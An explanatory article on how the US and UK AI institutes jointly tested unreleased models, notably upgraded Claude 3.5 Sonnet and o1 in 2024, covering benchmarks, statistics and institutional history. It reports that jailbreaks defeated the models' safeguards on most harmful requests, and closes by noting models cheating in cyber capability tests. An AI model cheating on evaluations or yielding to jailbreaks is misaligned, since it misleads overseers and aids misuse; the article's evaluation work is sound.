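# Joint testing of advanced AI systems by several governments before release

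## How governments came to test AI models together

In joint testing of advanced AI systems, two or more governments examine the same AI model and compare what they find. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Since November 2023, several governments have set up public bodies for this work, commonly called institutes, though their official titles vary.

In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the developers released them. Wider groups that include Singapore, Japan and other partners have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, mainly to compare and improve their methods. None of the published reports on these wider exercises describes a test of an unreleased model.

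### What happens in a test before release

In a pre-release test, the developer gives an institute temporary access to a new model. The institute's staff measure what the model can do in areas where misuse could cause great harm, and they try to break its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. They then report to the developer, who can still fix weaknesses before the model's release.

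*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models, after about a year of work. The institute examined chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society (such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs), models that act on their own, and safeguards. It stressed that its tests did not certify a system as safe, because it considered the science too young for anyone to draw that conclusion from them.

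Time is the main constraint, so UK AISI divided its testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks with outside experts and perhaps a study of human volunteers. The three tiers would probably take more than a month if run one after another. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, and earlier drafts had set 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

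Governments have two reasons to test models that developers already test themselves. The first is independence. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued in 2023 that companies should not "mark their own homework". The second is knowledge. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, a tester needs to know where attackers get stuck, and much of that information is secret, available to state bodies but usually not to companies. In practice, though, the American institute leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

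### The working vocabulary

Most tests start from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models, such as a hundred virology questions with an answer key. Questions alone reveal little about what a model can do with tools, so institutes also test *agents*, which are models connected to software tools that work towards a goal in repeated steps. An agent looking for a password on a practice server, for example, lists the folders, reads the result and picks its next command. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools and a record of its earlier steps. In the password example, it passes each command to the server and brings back the reply. UK AISI makes heavy use of tasks in this style, known as capture-the-flag challenges, because a computer can score them by checking whether the agent found the hidden text.

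*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. For example, if an agent runs out of steps halfway through a task, a tester might raise the limit from 20 steps to 100. Elicitation can also involve extra training, or bypassing safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) conceded that a determined attacker might draw out far more ability than its own efforts had. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

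*Pass@N* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Two institutes could correctly report very different scores for the same model if they chose different values of N. For example, if a model has an independent 20 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task, its expected Pass@1 is 20 per cent and its expected Pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's output, for instance by checking a free-text answer about a laboratory procedure against an expert's marking scheme. UK AISI calibrates its judge models against marks from human experts. A *transcript* is the full record of what a model received, wrote and did during a test. A reader may find that an agent failed a hacking task only because the practice server had crashed.

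### How far to trust a score

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of tasks would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how much. For N tasks whose individual scores have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is

SE = s / √N

and where each task is simply passed or failed, with a share p passed, this comes to about √(p(1 − p)/N). A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

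The formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool, but often they are not. If the 100 tasks fall into ten groups of ten, and a model that solves one task in a group solves them all, the test has in effect only ten independent tasks and the standard error is over 15 points.

More important, the formula accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out errors from weak elicitation, a judge model that grades too generously, a broken tool, or tasks that have little to do with the danger being tested. None of these errors shrinks as N grows, so an institute can report a very precise figure for a badly configured model with no sign of the problem. A second institute with its own set-up might catch it, which is one of the better arguments for testing together.

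### Why test together, and how closely

The other arguments for joint testing are more practical. Few people understand both language models and subjects such as nerve agents, and some institutes are small. The American one has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer in the last weeks before a release would also rather deal with one request for access than ten. Finally, safeguards that work in English may fail in Korean or Swahili, and a British or American team is poorly placed to judge answers in those languages.

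Joint testing also has drawbacks. A government's secret knowledge makes it a useful tester, but that knowledge is the hardest thing for it to share with another government. Agreeing on a method takes time, and there is little of it before a release. If the shared method is flawed, everyone who uses it can make the same mistake.

The benefits of a joint test depend on how closely the institutes work together. In the loosest arrangement, each institute runs its own tests on the same model, and staff then discuss and interpret the results together. This allows a wide range of tests and lets each institute keep its own tests private, but the institutes don't directly check each other's individual results.

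A closer arrangement is for the institutes to run the same tests separately, which makes any disagreement informative. For example, two institutes might give one model the same 100 tasks and find that it solves 60 for one and 48 for the other. If they had used different tasks, the standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 7 points, and chance could easily explain it. With the same tasks, they can compare results task by task. If the model solved 14 tasks only in the first institute's set-up and 2 only in the second's, the standard error of the gap falls to about 3.8 points. Chance is then a poor explanation, and staff can look for the cause in the 16 pairs of transcripts where the results differed.

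Institutes can also design one test and divide the work by language or kind of task. This saves the most labour, but only one team sees each part unless the plan includes some overlap.

### From Bletchley to the Network

Joint testing got its first international backing at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The text on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), dates from the second day. The participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

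The document is an unsigned chair's statement, Britain's record of what those present "recognised" and what their governments "plan" to do. They accepted that models should be tested before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of the testing. The governments planned to invest in their own testing staff, to work towards shared methods and, in time, shared standards, and to explore lending each other personnel. The arrangement was plainly voluntary, though the word "voluntary" never appears, since the text contains no duty on a company to hand over a model and no penalty for refusing.

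Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was less enthusiastic. He said in the same release that voluntary commitments were good but would not mean much without more accountability.

Under one provision, each government was to ensure the testing of models "developed within their countries", working with like-minded governments as appropriate. Most of the companies present were American, so most of this responsibility fell to the US government. Results were to be shared with countries where people would only use the models, when this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately". The provision also restated those countries' duty to protect their own citizens. It did not specify how an institute in one country would get access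 to an unreleased model from another.

Britain launched UK AISI at the summit and wanted its testing process ready for the models due in 2024. Britain and Singapore also agreed to build testing tools together. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised that her country's new institute, US AISI, would work "in lockstep" with the British one.

The two governments turned that promise into a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, the institutes would develop common tests for models and agents, carry out at least one joint exercise and look into exchanging staff. The exercise was to use a publicly accessible model, but within the year they had tested unreleased models together. Both governments also committed to seeking similar agreements with other countries. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the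 Norwegian company Iris.ai, welcomed the deal but warned that an arrangement between two countries would need other voices, especially European ones, to work globally.

In November 2024, ten members founded a wider body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Compared with the governments in the Bletchley statement, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy no longer had seats of their own. The Network, whose members later changed its name and mandate, gave the institutes a permanent place to try out methods together, but no right to see a developer's unreleased model.

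### The institutes' changing names

The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The initials stayed the same.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as Commerce Secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the centre was still supposed to uphold national security standards.

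The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST edited its general page on the subject, now *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's new name on 12 October. NIST's page for the centre gives no date or reason for the change, but the order is likely the cause, which would place the change between 29 September and 12 October.

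The new wording does not change the kind of system the centre tests. Under the order, "super intelligence" covers whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Who directs the centre may matter more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that by November 2026 the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this could lead to softer findings about the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

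## The American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after US AISI and UK AISI had both tested it. The institutes published their findings on 19 November. This was the first time they had published results from testing the same unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), but they had worked together before. Earlier that month, UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, mentioned in *Our First Year* several joint exercises with the American government since April.

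US AISI and UK AISI set out their methods and results in a joint technical report of nearly fifty pages. The scores are now out of date, because UK AISI found with its own tasks that by 2026 the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months. The procedure is still worth studying closely because it shows what two governments could learn about a model in a short time, and how much of that they learned by working together.

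### Access and procedure

The two institutes got access in different ways. US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The British arrangement began at a May 2023 meeting, where the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let Sunak's government test their models early, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to share the weights, their most valuable property, and the officials settled for testing models on the companies' own computers.

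That created a new worry that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

Once they had access to the upgraded Sonnet, both institutes followed the same steps. Staff first ran early versions of their tests on a development set, a group of practice tasks. They read the results by hand to find problems, such as an unclear instruction, that had lowered the model's performance for reasons unrelated to its ability. They changed the prompts and test environments to fix these problems, then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model.

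The last review mattered because it found faults in the scored tests that made the model look less capable. In UK AISI's cyber tests, a Python tool kept timing out, and the prompt left out the name of the machine the agent was supposed to attack. The model's score rose when staff repaired these faults. Staff also found cases where the agent had obtained the hidden text but submitted it in the wrong format, and they counted those as successes.

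### The agent and the models used for comparison

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent in a simple loop. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and proposed an action. The scaffold then ran the matching command in an isolated virtual environment and returned the result. The loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

The tools varied with the task. Agents could usually run commands on a Linux machine, run Python programs, and create or edit files. For cyber tasks they also had Ghidra, which turns compiled software into readable code. A separate tool let agents submit an answer, which usually ended the attempt. They could keep trying on tasks where a real user could easily see whether the answer worked.

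The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, the August version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-preview from September. The comparison bears on whether the release would give people abilities they could not already get elsewhere. Only US AISI reported results for o1-preview, and only in biology and cyber.

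### Biology

All the published biology results come from US AISI. It ran 1,166 of the 1,967 questions in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory work, covering five of the eight categories. Experts with doctoral-level training had already answered LAB-Bench questions, which provided a human score for comparison.

The experts could skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer every one. To make the scores comparable, US AISI gave the experts the average score from random guessing on each question they skipped, so a skipped question with four options earned a quarter of a mark.

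The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts at planning the copying of DNA, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and reading figures from research papers. It roughly matched them at reading tables. It beat them only in SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and then only slightly and with the help of tools.

Those tools were a Python interpreter and some standard biology packages. SeqQA questions often require computation on long strings of letters, which a short program does more reliably than a language model alone. Without the tools, the model scored significantly below the experts on the same questions, so testing it only in a chat window would have underestimated its abilities. The version with tools is the fairer comparison because the human experts had tools too. It is also closer to real use, since anyone using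 the model for laboratory work could give it a Python interpreter.

The same tools had no clear effect on the DNA-copying questions, but there were only 33 of them. With so few questions, the standard error of a score can be almost 9 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement.

A larger limitation is that LAB-Bench measures ordinary research skills. US AISI's published tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons or other plainly dangerous work, which the institutes listed as a subject for later evaluations. They also wanted open-ended questions, which a model can't answer by eliminating wrong options, and studies of people doing real laboratory tasks with a model's help. In later tests with open-ended questions, UK AISI found that models first reached its expert baseline in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60 per cent.

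UK AISI also tested the upgraded Sonnet's biological abilities, but the joint report's only sentence on the outcome states that the institute was not publishing its findings in this area "at this time". It gave no specific reason. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out a general policy of publishing only part of its results and withholding proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. That policy would cover alarming findings, but also reassuring ones from a test that could itself teach somebody something dangerous, so the decision not to publish is poor evidence of what the institute found.

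Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on the first could do the same for the second. The magazine reported that the institute used tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The approach keeps secrets off the companies' computers, but it works only to the extent that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

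### Cyber

Both institutes published cyber results, using different sets of tasks. UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 15 from a public student competition and 32 private. The answers to private tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. Expert reviewers rated each task's difficulty by the kind of person they would expect to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

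The upgraded Sonnet solved 90 per cent of 29 non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10), against 82 per cent for the earlier Sonnet. It solved 36 per cent of 14 apprentice tasks, against 29 per cent. The apprentice scores differ by only one task, five against four, and the standard error on the upgraded model's score is about 13 points. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, repeats the apprentice percentages without the number of tasks.

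On the harder tasks, UK AISI staff gave the model hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, to see how much help it needed. On one task with three security flaws, the model consistently found two but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. On another, it received the right strategy and an outline of the code but still failed to write a working attack. On a third, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Helping the model showed that it was better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them, which a plain score of three failures would not have shown. This difference matters if a human attacker can exploit the weaknesses the model finds.

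US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 (32.5 per cent) at least once, and the best reference model solved 14. The upgraded Sonnet had the highest average success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1), at 26.5 per cent, but the earlier Sonnet and o1-preview were both within 1.2 percentage points, and the standard error was 6.6 points.

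Cybench also includes the time the first team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, which allows a rough comparison with human performance. No model solved any challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes, and the hardest one in the set took almost 25 hours.

The two institutes' scores, 90 per cent in one test and 32.5 per cent in another, differ mostly because they chose different tasks. They largely agree on what the upgrade changed. UK AISI found a modest gain on its easier tasks, especially in exploiting known kinds of weakness, and US AISI found no difference larger than its measurement error.

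### Software and AI development

The institutes tested software skills because a model that can improve other models might speed up AI research, or help someone build a specialised system for causing harm. US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to make a machine-learning program better or faster. One task was to train a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs.

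Each task has its own measure of success, so US AISI converted the results to a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline)

The baseline is usually the program the agent starts with. An agent that improves nothing scores 0 per cent, and one that matches the best human entry on a public leaderboard scores 100. Some tasks had no leaderboard, so for those a score of 100 meant the best possible result.

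The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57 per cent. The earlier Sonnet was next, with 48 per cent in the report's summary and 46 in its detailed results. US AISI did not consider the improvement statistically significant, and the wide variation between tasks explains why. Scores rose from 43 per cent with the earlier model to 80 per cent with the upgraded one at forecasting the course of Parkinson's disease, but fell from 47 to 10 per cent at making a language model run faster. The 11-point gap in the detailed results has a standard error of about 8 points when the models are compared task by task.

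UK AISI used 14 families of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR, an independent research group that also assessed the model for Anthropic. They included software engineering tasks, such as repairing a faulty Linux server, and general reasoning tasks, such as finding facts on the web. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded 66 per cent of the time on software engineering, compared with 64 per cent for the earlier version. The gap was wider on general reasoning, where the upgraded model scored 47 per cent and GPT-4o, the next best model, scored 35 per cent.

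TIME reported that the two institutes had found the model better at software engineering than any other they had tested. Its average scores were the highest, but its lead over its predecessor was within the uncertainty of the American test and only two points in the British one. UK AISI also disclosed that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

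| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Earlier Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, non-expert level (29 tasks, Pass@10) | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 52% | – |
| Cyber, apprentice level (14 tasks, Pass@10) | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 0% | – |
| Cybench (40 tasks, Pass@1) | US AISI | 26.5% | 25.3% | 19.0% | 25.8% |
| MLAgentBench (9 tasks, normalised score) | US AISI | 57% | 46% | 23% | – |
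| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 48% | – |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 29% | 35% | – |

### Safeguards

The clearest results were about the model's safeguards. Both institutes sent the upgraded Sonnet harmful requests, with and without *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's refusals. Some of the jailbreaks were already public.

When US AISI made harmful requests without a jailbreak, 98 per cent of the model's answers received the lowest of five grades for helpfulness. With each of the four jailbreaks it tested, at least half of the answers received one of the top two grades. UK AISI found that one jailbreak, written for the earlier Sonnet, made the upgraded model comply with 78 per cent of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98 per cent within five attempts. It concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.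 Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other public models.

The earlier Sonnet had complied with 99 per cent of the same requests at the first attempt. UK AISI warned against concluding from this difference that the upgrade had strengthened the safeguards. A jailbreak tuned to one model generally works less well on another, and no one had tuned this one to the new model. A different jailbreak worked better on the upgraded Sonnet than on the earlier one.

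UK AISI also checked whether jailbreaking made the model less competent, since a jailbroken model that gives useless answers is less of a threat. It asked the model harmless graduate-level science questions with and without the jailbreak. The scores were almost the same, at 60.1 per cent with the jailbreak and 60.6 per cent without it.

Both institutes used judge models to grade the answers. US AISI staff graded 50 answers by hand and adjusted their judge until it gave similar marks. The adjusted judge matched the staff exactly on 32 of the 50. It gave a higher grade than the staff on 14 of the other 18, though most of its errors were by a single grade. Since staff had tuned the judge on those same 50 answers, it probably did somewhat worse on new ones. The share of answers in the top two grades is therefore likely to be a little too high, but not by enough to make the safeguards look effective.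 UK AISI gave its judge the simpler task of deciding whether the model had complied at all, and human reviewers agreed with more than 90 per cent of the positive verdicts they checked.

### How joint was it?

The institutes called the exercise joint, but NIST also described it as "separate but complementary tests". MLex put "joint" in quotation marks and preferred "parallel", which seems fair because each institute chose and ran its own tests and published its results under its own name.

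US AISI and UK AISI used the same basic agent loop and set of reference models, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. US AISI ran both of its agent benchmarks on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, and got two of its four jailbreaks from UK AISI. This must have saved US AISI some work, and it gave both institutes a wider view than either would have had alone.

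The main benefit was that different tests agreed, which makes their conclusions more trustworthy than those of a single test. Two sets of cyber tasks, chosen by different people, both suggested that the upgrade did not greatly improve the model's hacking ability. Two safeguard tests with different graders both found that the protections could be overcome. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the institutes had built their agents independently, because a weakness in the shared design could have lowered both sets of cyber scores.

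The exercise could not show whether either institute's numbers were right, because neither repeated the other's capability tests. If UK AISI's 36 per cent was wrong because of a remaining fault in its software, the American results would not have revealed it. In biology, the public can't make even a rough comparison, because only one half of the work is available.

The two institutes came closest to repeating each other's tests on safeguards. Both took requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and both applied the same British jailbreak. But UK AISI counted answers that complied, while US AISI graded how helpful they were. An answer with one useful detail in a page of vague advice could count as compliance under the British method and score two out of five under the American one. UK AISI's figure of 78 per cent compliance is compatible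 with US AISI's finding that at least half of the answers scored four or five, but neither result confirms the other. If each institute had also graded a sample of the other's transcripts, they could have separated differences in the model's behaviour from differences in marking, with little extra work.

### What the institutes said their results could not support

US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they had access to the model for only a limited period, though they did not publish how long. They expected users, who would have it for months, to find better ways of using it and more thorough ways of getting past its safeguards.

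They also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a human to do it. For the price of a week of a specialist's work, an attacker could give a model many more than ten attempts or build a better agent around it, so the scores may understate what the model could do. Letting each attempt run longer would probably have changed little, at least on Cybench, where cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 reduced the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point.

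The institutes deliberately tuned their agents to work well with the two versions of Claude, so as not to miss a real jump in the new model's abilities. This may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage, so the comparison between the two Sonnets is more reliable than any ranking of Anthropic against OpenAI.

The report opens with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model, or any part of it, was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had examined a few areas, using methods that were still developing, in a pre-release version that might differ from later ones. They also lacked information needed to judge the actual risk, such as who would want to misuse the model and what other protections would hinder them.

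Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the model, mentions the joint test but gives none of its results. Anthropic made the decision itself, judging from its own analysis that the upgraded Sonnet did not need the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, which its internal safety policy reserves for more dangerous models. It reported stronger abilities in every risk area it had examined, but none strong enough to require those protections.

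### Serious findings without consequences

The day after the results came out, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that they had no consequences. The group argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) that any other industry would recall a key product that failed key safety tests and delay the next version. The model had been on sale for four weeks by the time the public learned that both institutes had broken its safeguards. The group was also alarmed that the model could match or beat experts at manipulating DNA and protein sequences. It wanted Congress to give US AISI a formal legal basis and more power to continue its work.

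The biological half of this argument is overstated. The model did slightly better than experts in one category of multiple-choice questions and significantly worse in three others. It also did not fail a safety test in the way a car fails a crash test, because nobody had set a pass mark. The point about safeguards is much harder to dismiss, because two governments had found before release that known methods defeated them, and neither had the power to make the company wait.

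The institutes had already said that they did not see this as their job. In February 2024 UK AISI wrote that it was not a regulator or responsible for developers' decisions to release. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorsed a model, and that its tests were meant to give governments evidence for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Irving also gave TIME the institute's usual scientific reason, that its tests could find dangers but not rule them out.

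This explains why an institute should not declare a model safe. It is a weaker answer to the Center for AI Policy, which had complained about what happens when testers find a problem. A test that is too weak to certify a model as safe can still show that its safeguards fail. In 2024 neither institute had the authority to require a developer to fix such a failure before release. UK AISI also depended on the companies' goodwill for access, and Irving acknowledged that a purely voluntary system made it hard not to want to stay on good terms with them.

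Informal pressure may still have some effect. Davies, a computer scientist at UK AISI, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute usually passes on the problems it finds, and the companies try to fix them and report back. Outsiders can't check how well this worked for the upgraded Sonnet, because neither the joint report nor Anthropic's addendum describes any change made in response to the findings. By May 2026 UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, though in some cases the gaps had become harder to exploit. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other.

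## The American and British test of OpenAI's o1, 2024

US AISI and UK AISI published their second report on a jointly tested model, OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but leaves out the results, so the public did not know what they had found until the report came out.

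US AISI and UK AISI kept the procedure and disclaimer from the Sonnet test and added the upgraded Sonnet to the public models they used for comparison. Their official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, concluded that o1 was largely on par with those models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. In the cyber tests, o1 ranked first in the American test but behind the upgraded Sonnet in the British one.

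### Testing an unfinished version

OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of o1 that did not have all the mitigations it planned for the release. This version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. These faults are serious in an agent, because a misplaced bracket can waste a step or lose a finished answer, however much the model knows about hacking.

Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. They then ran the full set of tests, found that some faults remained, returned to the practice tasks to reduce those faults, and ran all the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might still do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version.

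The faults may have affected o1's results in the British software tests. UK AISI had checked its software agent for serious errors by running practice tasks on the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, and did no further tuning to raise scores. In one family of tasks, Bugged Tools, an agent has to answer questions correctly even though its tools may be broken. o1 succeeded 24 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for its predecessor, o1-preview. Across all 14 families of shorter tasks in the detailed results, o1 trailed o1-preview by 5 percentage points on a single attempt. Without Bugged Tools, the gap is under 2 points.

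o1 may have been worse at noticing broken tools, but UK AISI did not read all the transcripts from these tasks and acknowledged that small formatting errors could have turned some successes into failures. With ten attempts, o1 averaged 84 per cent on the shorter tasks, the highest of any model, which would fit a capable model that sometimes had trouble using its tools.

The missing mitigations could have had the opposite effect, since ordinary users would get less help than the scores suggest if the released model refused more requests than the tested one. The results are therefore best read as a rough lower estimate of what o1 could do, and they are a poor guide to how the finished product would behave.

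### Two cyber tests, two rankings

US AISI again used Cybench, where o1 had a Pass@10 of 45 per cent. The best of the older models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, each reached 35 per cent.

UK AISI again used 47 public and private challenges. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 had a Pass@10 of 79 per cent and the upgraded Sonnet 90 per cent. The institutes published two different results for o1 at the harder "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and it did not beat the best older model in either. The list of main findings in the technical report gives 46 per cent for both models, while the detailed results and the official summary give o1 36 per cent. The lower figure is probably right, since it appears in two places, but it does not match a whole number of the 13 tasks at this level (five would be 38 per cent).

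Both tests could be sound and still give different results, because a model's average score depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A solves 60 per cent of cryptography tasks and 40 per cent of all others, while model B solves 30 per cent and 50 per cent. If cryptography makes up 40 per cent of a test, A averages 48 per cent and B 42. If it makes up 10 per cent, A averages 42 per cent and B 48.

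Cryptography accounts for 15 of the 40 Cybench challenges, and o1 solved three of those that no other model did. It had almost no lead on the remaining 25, where it solved 12 and the older models together solved the same 12. UK AISI sorted its tasks by skill, such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and working across a network. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved no task that the other models had all missed.

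The two tests also differed in difficulty. Most British tasks were at the two lower levels, while Cybench's tasks come from professional-level competitions. The agents also differed in detail, which matters for a model with faulty tool use. Part of the disagreement may be chance. If the British set had the same 29 non-expert tasks as the Sonnet test, the gap between 79 and 90 per cent is only three tasks and has a standard error of nearly 10 points. UK AISI described o1 as within the margin of error of the best older models.

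So neither result supports a general claim that o1 was better or worse at hacking than the upgraded Sonnet. The cryptography finding is narrower and better supported, though it should also be interpreted with some care.

### What a lead of four tasks is worth

On Cybench, 45 and 35 per cent of 40 tasks are 18 and 14 tasks. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be

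√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points

and the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point lead would run from about −12 to +32. That is compatible with a large advantage for o1, or with a moderate one for the older model.

But the models attempted the same tasks, and US AISI published each model's success rate on every one, so anyone can compare them task by task. o1 solved every challenge that any older model solved. It solved four tasks that the upgraded Sonnet did not, and the two had the same result on the other 36. Comparing them this way lowers the standard error of the gap to just under 5 points, which makes o1's lead about two standard errors.

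This is much better evidence, but it still depends on four tasks. If each task had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when the models disagree on so few tasks.

The ten attempts at each task help to distinguish real differences between models from luck. Of the three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved, it solved one, called Permuted, in all ten attempts, which luck can hardly explain. It solved another in three attempts and the last in only one. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so an older model might have been just as good at the last challenge and had worse luck.

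The claim that o1 solved everything the others did is just as fragile. On a web challenge called motp, o1 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while another model succeeded in six. If o1's one successful attempt had failed, the claim would have been false. Similarly, in the British results, o1 failed all ten attempts at a non-expert task that each version of Sonnet had solved only once in ten.

The first human team to solve each of the three cryptography challenges had taken at most 65 minutes, and o1 solved no challenge that had taken longer than 75 minutes, the same limit as in the Sonnet test. o1 kept solving more challenges as it used more steps, after the other models had levelled off, so the limit of 100 messages may have lowered its score. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

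A similar comparison of the British results would need each model's score on each task, but UK AISI published only averages and a few examples. Later official guidance has moved towards more detailed analysis. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. ExecutiveGov, a news site on American government contracting, reported that mixed models, which can separate task difficulty from an AI model's ability, can measure uncertainty more precisely if the mixed models are correctly specified.

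### Cyber agencies read the transcripts

US AISI also had help from experts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. They joined US AISI's own experts in reading transcripts from o1 and the older models. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were, and on how each model's strengths and weaknesses might carry over to real operations.

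An expert reading a transcript can tell whether the agent found a real weakness but got the last command wrong, or guessed the answer to a puzzle that no real attacker would face. Such expert review has become more important since 2024. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

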